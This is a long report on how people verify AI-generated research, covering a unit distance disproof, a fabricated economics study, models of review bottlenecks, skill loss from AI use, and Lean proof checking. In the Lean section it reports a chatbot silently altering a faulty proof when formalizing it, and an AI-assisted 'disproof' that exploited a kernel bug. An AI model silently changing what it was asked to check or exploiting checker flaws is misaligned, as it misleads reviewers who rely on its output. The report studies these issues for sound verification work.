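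Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI, including Alon and Bloom, published a simplified version of the proof with their reflections in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The reflections show how unevenly the necessary knowledge was spread. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. OpenAI's staff had asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he had that background. He soon convinced himself that it was correct, although he had little experience with the unit distance problem. Melanie Matchett Wood had not heard of the problem until she heard of its solution.

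The nine signatures therefore did not represent nine full checks, but fewer than nine people could check the whole proof. The proof connects two fields, but a checker needed expertise mainly in one, because the geometric part relies mostly on counting and averaging arguments that a number theorist can follow. Victor Wang, another of the nine, said the complete argument fits in a few pages for readers who have taken a first graduate course or two in the subject, which made it relatively easy to verify. He added that a somewhat longer argument might have been harder to verify, because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details.

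Thomas Bloom's explanation of why mathematicians had missed the construction also suggests why it was easier to check than to find. Checking the finished proof requires only enough knowledge of the relevant theory. Finding the construction also required someone to spend significant time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, and think it worthwhile to extend his construction to other number systems.

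Gowers describes a way to quantify the difference between finding a proof and checking it. Suppose the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct a proof is *k* bits long, and the reconstruction then takes time *t*. "Look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint. An expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible sequences, so he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by something like 2^*k* + *t*. A written proof supplies all the hints, so checking it takes time closer to *t*. If *k* were 20, the reader would be spared about a million guesses. But *t* is the time an expert takes, so the reader still needs expertise.

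Wood believes that if the same experts had come together a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had worked for about as long as they spent on the AI's proof, they would have found one. In her view, the bigger obstacle was that they had no reason to come together. If she is right, checking the proof saved the experts little time in this case compared with searching for a counterexample themselves. Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests that the search was harder than she thinks, since he had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems and made no progress.

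Wood also warns against generalizing from a success. The published result leaves out all the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. A checker who receives mostly wrong proofs must find the flaw in each, and finding a subtle flaw in a persuasive text can take longer than reading a correct proof.

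### A study that crossed fields

Much research has no certificate and no agreed test of success. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This partly relieves the worry about checking, because AI is strongest where its work is easiest to check. It also means that AI is more likely to be wrong on open-ended tasks, where checkers most need broad judgement.

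A study written by a person shows what can happen when research crosses fields. Toner-Rodgers (2024) claimed in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that a large US company had given an AI tool to randomly chosen scientists among the 1,018 in its laboratory, and that those with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, which led to 39 percent more patent filings. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

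Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, wrote a paper that combined labor economics with materials science, machine learning and the workings of industrial laboratories. Its most prominent readers were experts in labor economics. David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, both economists at MIT, championed it, and an audience at the National Bureau of Economic Research received it well. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that witnesses were citing it in Congress by November 2024.

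It is not clear who doubted the paper first. The chemist Robert Palgrave was skeptical when it came out, mainly because the novelty of a material is hard to define. Stuart Buck, who writes about research policy, also questioned it publicly, apparently before the end of 2024. In Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud*, he recalls reading the whole paper, including the appendices, and asking whether a first-year student could have classified 3,000 sets of laboratory notes by hand, in several unfamiliar technical fields. Others had private doubts, and some people told Buck that even asking was a breach of etiquette.

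Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, raised the doubts that led to an investigation. He wrote to Autor and Acemoglu on January 5, 2025. Drawing on his own field, he thought the tool was too good for when the company had supposedly introduced it. His other reasons required only general knowledge of industry. He knew of just two US materials companies with so many scientists, and he wondered why either would keep such a success secret.

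Some flaws did require a specialist to spot. Ben Shindel, who trained in materials science, listed them in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* after MIT's announcement. The paper measured how much each new material's atomic structure differed from those of known materials and put all the results on a single scale. Shindel objected that a new alloy and a new polymer differ from their predecessors in such different ways that a common scale would need sophisticated adjustments, which the paper never mentioned. He thought an economics journal might have missed errors like this. He also suspected that some materials scientist had seen through the paper early but had no quick way to tell the economists discussing it.

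The case supports the second premise less than it first seems to. Reviewers may have to check all of a result before accepting it, but one serious flaw is enough to reject it. Elkan and Buck could therefore raise decisive doubts without knowing everything the paper drew on. Their method works best on claims that are too good to be true. If a small laboratory had fabricated a study with modest results, they might have found nothing to question.

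Checking whether the data existed required access to people and records, which no amount of expertise could replace. Corning and 3M, the two companies Elkan had in mind, both told Dugan and Lahart that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with Toner-Rodgers. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. Anyone with access to his drafts could also have noticed that the number of research teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September. Buck wants researchers to routinely ask where company data came from, as a bank asks about the source of a down payment. The second premise does not account for this check, which requires no breadth of knowledge.

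### AI as an aid to the checker

The AI systems that produce research across many fields might also help people read it. Jones points out that AI models train on almost everything people have written, so they have far more breadth than any human expert. If a model could explain unfamiliar fields well enough to raise each reviewer's effective breadth from 0.1 to 0.25, the result in the first example would need two reviewers instead of five, with one join instead of four.

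In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue on general grounds that AI should be expected to help scientists without replacing them. They treat it as a tool for searching among possible questions, ideas, designs and tests, and they expect its benefits to grow with the share of scientists who are expert in using it. They consider human judgement, such as sensitivity to context and the ability to think of possible causes, indispensable where data are sparse. Their argument is about producing research, so, like Jones's, it has to be extended to checking.

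The people who checked the results above used AI. Tao discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a chatbot and had it confirm several of his calculations. Alon and colleagues thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference for one inequality in their proof. Shindel used AI search tools to test his hunch that very few companies could employ so many materials scientists.

In each case the user knew enough to judge the answer or could look it up. The reference for the inequality was a paper from 1989, which a reader can consult without trusting ChatGPT. A reviewer who learns a whole field from a model is in a weaker position, because a beginner can't easily tell a good explanation from a plausible bad one. If the explanation comes from the system that produced the result, it may repeat the error the reviewer is looking for, and the reviewer would still be relying on that system even after hours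 of careful reading.

The aid is more trustworthy when it gives the reviewer something to test. Cunningham recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it. For mathematics and code, this can make a difficult check easy. This is harder for a study like Toner-Rodgers's, because a model can explain how to compare crystal structures but cannot determine from the text whether anyone measured them.

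## Economic models in which checking is the scarce resource

The number of research results and the hours available for checking them can both change, though the third premise, that AI systems produce results faster than experts can check them, takes both as given. When research gets cheaper, firms decide how much of it to check, editors change how they assign reviewers, and reviewers decide whether to volunteer. Economists have modeled these choices, with conflicting results on whether cheaper research increases or reduces the amount of reliable knowledge people have.

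### The gap between automating and checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in the economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. In the simplest version of their model, the two costs are

*c*_A = *i* / *K*

*c*_H = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is computing power combined with recorded knowledge. The expert has wage *w* and experience *S*. The time *t* is how long an error takes to show, which may be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment. AI does the task if *c*_A is below the wage, and people can afford to check the result only if *c*_H is below the budget for checking.

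The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose the wage and the budget are both 1, experience is 0.5, and *t* equals *i*, so errors take longer to appear in tasks that are harder to automate. People can then afford to check the easier half of all tasks. When *K* is 0.4, AI does the easiest 40 percent, and people can check all of them. When *K* reaches 0.9, AI does 90 percent, and the gap is 40 percentage points.

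The gap can mislead because it depends only on the sizes of two groups of tasks, not on how much they overlap. If AI did one half of all tasks and people could check only the other half, the gap would be zero even though nobody could check anything AI did. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

A firm may still have good reason to use AI for such tasks. Suppose a $50,000 check would catch a serious error that has a 2 percent chance of occurring. The error would do $10 million of harm, of which the firm would bear $1 million. Skipping the check costs the firm $20,000 on average, so it saves money by not checking, but the total harm averages $200,000. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms bear more of the harm. A laboratory has a similar incentive to skip checks if other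 people waste their time building on its false findings.

The widening of the gap follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and in the main model computing power lowers only the cost of automating. They also consider AI checkers, which get cheaper too, but assume that these share the blind spots of the systems they check.

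Once a machine can carry out a check, such as running a test on a program, they define it as execution rather than the scarce human work of verification. A proof that Lean can check therefore falls largely outside the bottleneck. The model fits best where feedback is slow or ambiguous, as with a drug that needs years of trials.

### How cheaper research can weaken peer review

Achim's model holds the number of researchers fixed. Peer review suffers in it even without a flood of papers, because researchers know how good their work is and the editor does not.

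The editor can see only a submission's scope, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is. Before anyone submits, the editor announces how intensively reviewers will examine work at each level of scope (the review depth). Deeper review establishes more knowledge but takes more of the reviewers' time. Greater scope eventually takes more of their time too. Researchers choose the available combination of scope and review depth that maximizes verified value (the scientific contribution that review is expected to establish) minus the cost of producing the work.

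An hour of review establishes more when the work is strong, so the editor wants to direct reviewers toward strong work. One way is to offer better review to ambitious submissions and rely on weaker researchers finding them too expensive to produce. This works only if, for a weak researcher,

gain from the better review ≤ extra cost of the greater scope

Suppose a weak researcher can expect a verified value of 2 from the review meant for weak work and 5 from the review meant for strong work. The gain from imitating a strong researcher is then 3. Imitation is not worthwhile if the greater scope takes extra effort equivalent to 4, but it becomes worthwhile if AI halves that effort to 2.

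The editor can respond by demanding even more scope, but that gives reviewers more to read. The editor can also make imitation less attractive by reviewing strong work less deeply and weak work more deeply. A third option is to stop distinguishing strong work from weak work. All three responses move reviewer time away from where it would establish the most knowledge. Achim proves that as production costs approach zero, preserving a fixed reward for submitting strong work eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget provides.

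A simplified example shows how much this could reduce the knowledge gained. Suppose an hour spent on strong work establishes 3 units of knowledge and an hour spent on weak work establishes 1. An editor who can devote 80 of 100 hours to strong work gets 260 units. If the editor has to divide the hours evenly between the two, the total falls to 200.

The loss then grows because reviewers volunteer less time. In the model, the hours they offer depend on how much an average hour contributes, which has fallen from 2.6 units to 2. If their hours fall in proportion, they give about 77 instead of 100, and the total drops to about 154 units.

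The editor cannot avoid the decline by finding a better rule. The rule that works best after production becomes cheaper would have yielded the same knowledge from the same reviewer time earlier, when imitation cost more and was less tempting, so the best earlier rule must have been at least as good. This argument holds only once production is so cheap that its cost keeps nobody from taking part. Before that point, cheaper production can help by bringing in researchers for whom submitting would otherwise cost too much.

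Beyond this threshold, verified knowledge and reviewer time cannot rise, but they need not keep falling. If the editor eventually treats all submissions alike, imitation can do no further harm and the decline stops. Under further conditions on how quality affects reviewing time, the decline continues indefinitely. Even then, society may be better off overall because it spends less on producing research.

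Some evidence suggests that old signals of quality are failing. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that manuscripts written with AI were less likely to be published when their writing was more sophisticated, while the opposite held for manuscripts written without it. Polished writing is different from scope, but it also used to take more effort to produce. Achim also cites a survey in which reviewers named a manuscript's expected contribution among their main reasons for agreeing to review it.

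The most important assumption in Achim's model is that AI makes papers easier to produce but leaves the work of reviewing unchanged. This may not hold, because reviewers already use AI to find references and confirm calculations, so reviewing may also get faster. Whether verified knowledge falls in practice depends on whether AI speeds up production more than reviewing, which Achim does not estimate.

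### What changes when editors can see quality

The fall disappears if the editor can observe quality directly. Nobody can then gain by imitating stronger work, so reducing the effort needed to produce work only makes it easier to take part. Verified knowledge and reviewer time both rise or stay the same.

This suggests giving editors better information before they assign reviewers. Reliable evidence about a study's methods, for example, would let them distinguish strong from weak work without asking authors to broaden the study. A formal proof lets the editor see one part of a paper's quality, but the editor still has to judge the specification and the theorem's importance.

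Better checking tools would also help by reducing the reviewer time each submission needs. Achim mentions automated checks of calculations, code and formal proofs. In his model, better tools and better information both increase verified knowledge, and reviewers respond by offering at least as much time as before.

Submission fees can offset the fall in the cost of imitation if they rise with scope. In the example above, the weak researcher gains 3 from imitation at an extra cost of 2, so a fee that is at least 1 higher for ambitious work removes the incentive to imitate. The strong researcher will still submit ambitious work if it is worth the extra cost and the fee. A flat fee does not help, because the researcher pays the same amount whether or not the work is ambitious. Journals that charge usually set flat fees. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6 percent charged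 for submission, with a median fee of $143.

Researchers could also pay for the reviewer time they use. In Achim's idealized market, each researcher bears the full cost of review, so cheaper production always raises the total benefit after costs. But a contract for careful reviewing is hard to write, since paying by the hour or by the report does not reward thoroughness.

### How one slow task limits the rest

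Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models AI in research, with a bottleneck that limits progress but never reverses it. The model divides research into tasks that depend on one another and combines their outputs with an average that gives more weight to the weakest task. A parameter θ sets the strength of the bottleneck, and when θ is −1 the average is the harmonic mean.

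Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, finding results and checking them. If *a* is the output of the first and *c* the output of the second, total output is

2 / (1/*a* + 1/*c*)

When finding and checking results each have a productivity of 1, the total is 1. If AI makes finding results 10 times as productive, the total rises to only 1.82. A thousandfold improvement brings it to 1.998, and no improvement in finding alone can take it above 2. If finding and checking both become 10 times as productive, the total rises to 10.

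This example keeps the effort spent on each task fixed. In Jones's full model, a laboratory can move its budget from tasks that have become cheap to those that remain slow. If finding results cost almost nothing, a laboratory that had split its budget evenly between finding and checking could spend nearly all of it on checking, and by his formula total output would approach 4 instead of 2. The third premise therefore depends partly on whether the people who used to produce results can and will check them.

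Jones applies the model to research spending as a whole, about a third of which goes to machines, buildings and other nonlabor inputs. With θ at −1, infinitely productive machines in that third would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the nonlabor tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people now do. Infinitely productive AI would multiply the rate of progress by at most 4 if it took over 25 percent of those tasks, and by at most 225 if it took over 90 percent. Jones expects the largest gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and smaller gains where experiments are much of the work.

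θ has an empirical estimate, about −1 in the median field, while the measurability gap has none. The estimate comes from the research described earlier on how weak members affect a team, so applying it to AI and human checkers requires a further assumption. Jones's model also treats checking like any other task. He notes that AI systems that verify their own work could reduce the need for human verification, in which case another task would become the bottleneck.

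AI could also change how much people have to learn. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model research as a two-stage process. AI condenses the existing stock of knowledge, and people use the condensed version to create new ideas. Their productivity first rises with the amount of material they receive, because they have more ideas to combine, and then falls as the amount overwhelms them.

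In one version of Mi and colleagues' formula, productivity peaks at about 2.7 units. If AI condensed 8 units to 4, each researcher's productivity would rise from 0.85 to 2.34. If it condensed 2 units to 1, productivity would fall from 2.47 to 1.00, because AI would have discarded material people could have used. They mention grooves designed for space shuttle runways, which later made highways safer. A tool built for highway engineers might have filtered them out.

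The result is more complicated over the long run, because the stock of knowledge grows too. Faster AI progress makes researchers more productive when they have either very little condensed knowledge to work with or more than they can handle. Between these cases, it makes each researcher less productive. Mi and colleagues call this the "AI trap". The economy still grows faster in the trap, but a larger share of its workers has to do research.

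Mi and colleagues do not estimate where any field lies on this curve. They also assume that only people create new ideas, which the AI proofs of 2026 contradict. They do not model reviewing, but their distinction is still useful there. A reviewer who reads an AI summary has less to absorb, but the summary may leave out the detail that would have exposed a mistake.

None of these models shows that checking must fall behind production. Catalini and colleagues and Achim assume that human scrutiny does not get cheaper as production does, while Jones leaves open how much of the work AI can take over. Direct measurements of the balance between production and checking are rare. In a survey that Achim cites, 46 percent of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey does not show how many errors they missed.

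### Whether people who delegate work learn to check it

The supply of checkers could shrink even if today's experts keep up. Catalini and colleagues assume that people gain experience by doing routine work and lose part of it every year. In their simplest version, experience settles at

*S* = (time on routine work + time on simulated practice) / rate of loss

If people spend 50 percent of their time on routine work and lose 10 percent of their experience a year, their stock of experience, *S*, is 5. If AI takes over enough of that work to cut their time on it to 20 percent, *S* falls to 2 and each check costs two and a half times as much. Spending another 30 percent of their time on simulated practice would bring *S* back to 5. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of the routine work that builds expertise the "missing junior loop".

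*Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that when students learn mathematics with AI, the competence they are least likely to build is the one they need to oversee it. A student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it may also be unable to judge an AI argument that relies on it. Weak students are also poor judges of their own understanding, so they may not notice when they need to check. This is a theoretical argument, but experiments have tested parts of it.

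*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many studies of how AI use affects people's skills. In the largest school trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to practice mathematics with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who practiced without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A second group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions, did 127 percent better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students who practiced without AI.

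Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among professional software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Engineers who had AI help scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterward than those who didn't, and they did not finish significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who engaged with it, but the engineers chose how to use the AI, so delegating may not have caused the difference.

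Even brief use of AI can make people worse at working without it. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people received 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5 on the first 12 and then had to work alone, while the rest had no assistance. Across the paper's trials, which had 1,222 participants in total, Fan reports that assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant down to about the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

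Some ChatGPT users hardly remember the work they hand in. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who used ChatGPT with 26 who did not. Immediately afterward, 48 percent of the ChatGPT users could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of the others. Two days later, 41 percent of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. The students without ChatGPT also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, so part of the difference may reflect time spent with the code. Recall also doesn't show whether a student could find a mistake in the code.

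### Evidence that AI can help people learn

Other trials found that people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and then tested everyone under supervision without it. Access raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who benefited most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

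AI can also help people practice a skill instead of doing the work for them. In a 968-person trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), people practiced empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. This resembles the simulated practice that Catalini and colleagues recommend, although empathic communication is a very different skill from checking a proof.

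These gains suggest that AI could speed up training, but the trials measured how much people learned, not how long they took to become experts. Jones's inventors needed decades of schooling and work to reach the frontier. Nobody can tell from a week-long trial whether AI would shorten that time by several years, or whether people who reached the frontier sooner would know enough to judge the research there.

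In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Heavy reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among users who seemed to substitute it for practice, but not among those who seemed to combine the two. Cause and effect are harder to separate in long-term data like these, because stronger or more motivated programmers may have been more likely to combine AI with practice.

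The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The researchers randomly varied the cost of AI help, but participants still decided whether to request it, so those who did may have been weaker at the puzzles from the start.

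### Whether checkers lose their skill

Studies of learning do not directly test the skill that matters most here, finding errors in new work without assistance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews the closest evidence. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people judged claims more accurately while AI assisted them, but their unaided accuracy at the start of each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over the weeks. The study had no group that practiced without AI, so something other than AI use, such as boredom, could have caused the decline.

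A more worrying example comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after clinics introduced AI-assisted detection, the adenoma detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. These doctors were already practicing, so the concern is that they lost a skill, rather than that they never learned it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so different patients or other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall.

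Trattner also cites evidence that harm is not inevitable. In a study of decision-making by Karny and colleagues (2024), AI improved people's immediate performance without a detectable loss of skill afterward. He concludes that none of this research replaces a delayed test of people's ability to verify claims. His proposed experiment would randomly assign people to check claims with AI, to check them without it, or to do something unrelated. All three groups would later judge new claims on their own. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people learn less from checking with AI than from ordinary practice, and comparing the first with the third would show whether they learn anything from it.

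Better checking tools could also erode the skills of the people who have to take over when the tools fail. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that pays both for an automated checker and for its staff to stay in practice. As the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organization spends less on maintaining it. In the paper's numerical illustration, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. But the organization then stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent if it had used the weaker checker.

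These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The organization in the model expects the loss and accepts it because the better checker lowers its total costs. The result is still a reason for caution about Achim's remedy, because better tools let reviewers verify more today, but a field that relies on them may have fewer people able to notice when the tools are wrong.

Other professions deal with this by requiring practice. Licensed operators of US nuclear reactors must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. US airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. Gan and Gan caution that hours of practice do not prove that people can still detect errors, and recommend testing them without the automated checker. A university department could plant known errors in proofs or data analyses and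 ask its students to find them without AI.

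## Proofs checked by computer

A shortage of skilled checkers matters less if something else can do their work. The fourth premise is that nothing else can, and mathematics is the hardest test of that premise. Proof assistants such as Lean checked some of the largest results of 2026, which experts would once have checked by reading the proofs.

The idea of checking proofs mechanically is about a century old. David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Anyone can check such a list without knowing what it is about. Mathematicians adopted the definition, but Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of nobody who has submitted an article whose proofs strictly followed it. Mathematicians leave most of the steps out of their articles and expect expert readers to supply them, whereas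 a proof assistant needs every step.

### How Lean checks a proof

This very small theorem states that if two claims are both true, they are also both true in the opposite order:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The statement comes before the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The statement is that, given two claims *p* and *q* and a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*", there is a proof of "*q* and *p*". In the proof, the right half of *h* proves *q*, the left half proves *p*, and the angle brackets join them into a pair.

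The kernel, the small core program that has to approve every proof, works out what each piece proves. A proof of *q* paired with a proof of *p* proves "*q* and *p*", which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If the author had written the two halves in the other order, the kernel would have derived "*p* and *q*" and rejected the proof. A human reader might have let the slip pass because the two statements mean the same thing.

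Longer proofs work the same way. Authors usually write short commands and let other software fill in the steps, but those steps must pass the kernel's checks, so nobody needs to trust the software or an AI system that wrote the commands.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998. According to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, part of their proof involved checking 23,000 inequalities. Twelve referees reviewed the proof for about four years and reported that they were 99 percent certain of it but could not check all the computer calculations.

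Hales then set out to have a computer check the whole proof. He started the project in 2003 and finished it in 2014 with about twenty collaborators. The referees had known enough mathematics but ran out of time and energy. The computer could do the checking they had been unable to finish, but it took people more than a decade to write the proof in a form it could check.

The effort required kept formal proofs rare. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists only a few other milestones from those years, including the four color theorem in 2004 and the odd order theorem in 2013, and recalls that mathematicians reacted very little. AI has removed much of the work. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis runs from October 6 to November 16, 2026.

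### What people still have to trust or read

When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms. A careful reader still depends on four things:

- the kernel, because a bug could make it accept an invalid step;
- the axioms, because an author can add a false one;
- the definitions, because a word such as "prime" means whatever the code defines it to mean;
- the specification, because the formal statement may differ from the theorem in the title.

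The axioms are the easiest to check, because one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland ran it on the Riemann archive and found only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two claims equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same, as when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as one fraction. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, lets them pick an element from any collection that is not empty. The list would also have shown any gap the author had left in the proof.

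Definitions and specifications need a reader who knows the subject. Buzzard gives an example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write this in Lean is

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The line is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

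An error that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because nobody can prove a false statement. Suppose the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem included the condition that *a* is less than 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem would be true only because it covered no cases. The kernel would accept a one-line proof that established nothing about Fermat's equation.

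Some real formalizations prove less than their titles suggest. About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. On Xena, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, in every dimension, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered more, but a reader who learns only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

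Even when the formal statement is right, the computer checks the formal proof, not the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorization is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot silently corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, so the successful check did not test the argument they had given it.

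They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. The Lean code still proves the main theorem, but a mathematician who builds on the paper's four-derivative version has no assurance from Lean that it is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than predicting whether a computer program will ever stop. People can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

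### Bugs in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd.

Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the disproof had an invalid expression there. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which every statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported the bug.

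The usual protection against bugs in a proof checker is to run the proof through a second checker that someone else wrote. If each checker has a 1 percent chance of accepting a given false proof and their bugs are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 0.01 percent.

The Collatz case shows how this calculation can go wrong. The code also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. That copy had an unrelated bug, absent from the current version, that let it accept the expression hidden from Lean's kernel. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Two checkers rarely make errors on the same proof by chance, but a deliberate search can find errors that coincide.

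AI has made such searches easier. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a model specialized in security to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. Lean's developers still prepared for this, and a public comparison now includes 36 checkers.

Joachim Breitner's own answer was a checker called con-leche. Under his supervision, Claude wrote both the program and a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory contains no contradiction. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

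The proof covers con-leche's source code, but a compiler bug could still introduce errors into the program that runs. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. The two versions use different compilers, which are very unlikely to share a bug.

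### The Riemann hypothesis archive

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note that describes the mathematics only in fragments, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The argument descends from a method that proved a similar statement about curves, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for carrying it over to the integers. The archive holds about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and not one explanatory comment. Alpöge writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. Nobody has read all 17 million lines, as Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

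The Lean and Mathlib communities could still certify the proof within a day because they only had to check four things, which Buzzard had published the week before: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug.

The first question had already been answered, because Mathlib, Lean's main library, contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. To answer the second, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.

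The third question is harder than it looks because an author could redefine a familiar term somewhere in the 17 million lines, so that the last theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis but is trivial. Volunteers guarded against this with a separate file that contains only the statement and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

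For the fourth, the volunteers exported the proof as a plain data file so that nothing in the archive could interfere with the checkers while they ran. Lean's own kernel and several others accepted it. According to Sutherland, nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Claude had written both the proof and con-leche, but not nanoda.

Outsiders can repeat such a check only if they have the computers for it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the exported Riemann proof with con-leche takes only about 50 gigabytes of memory.

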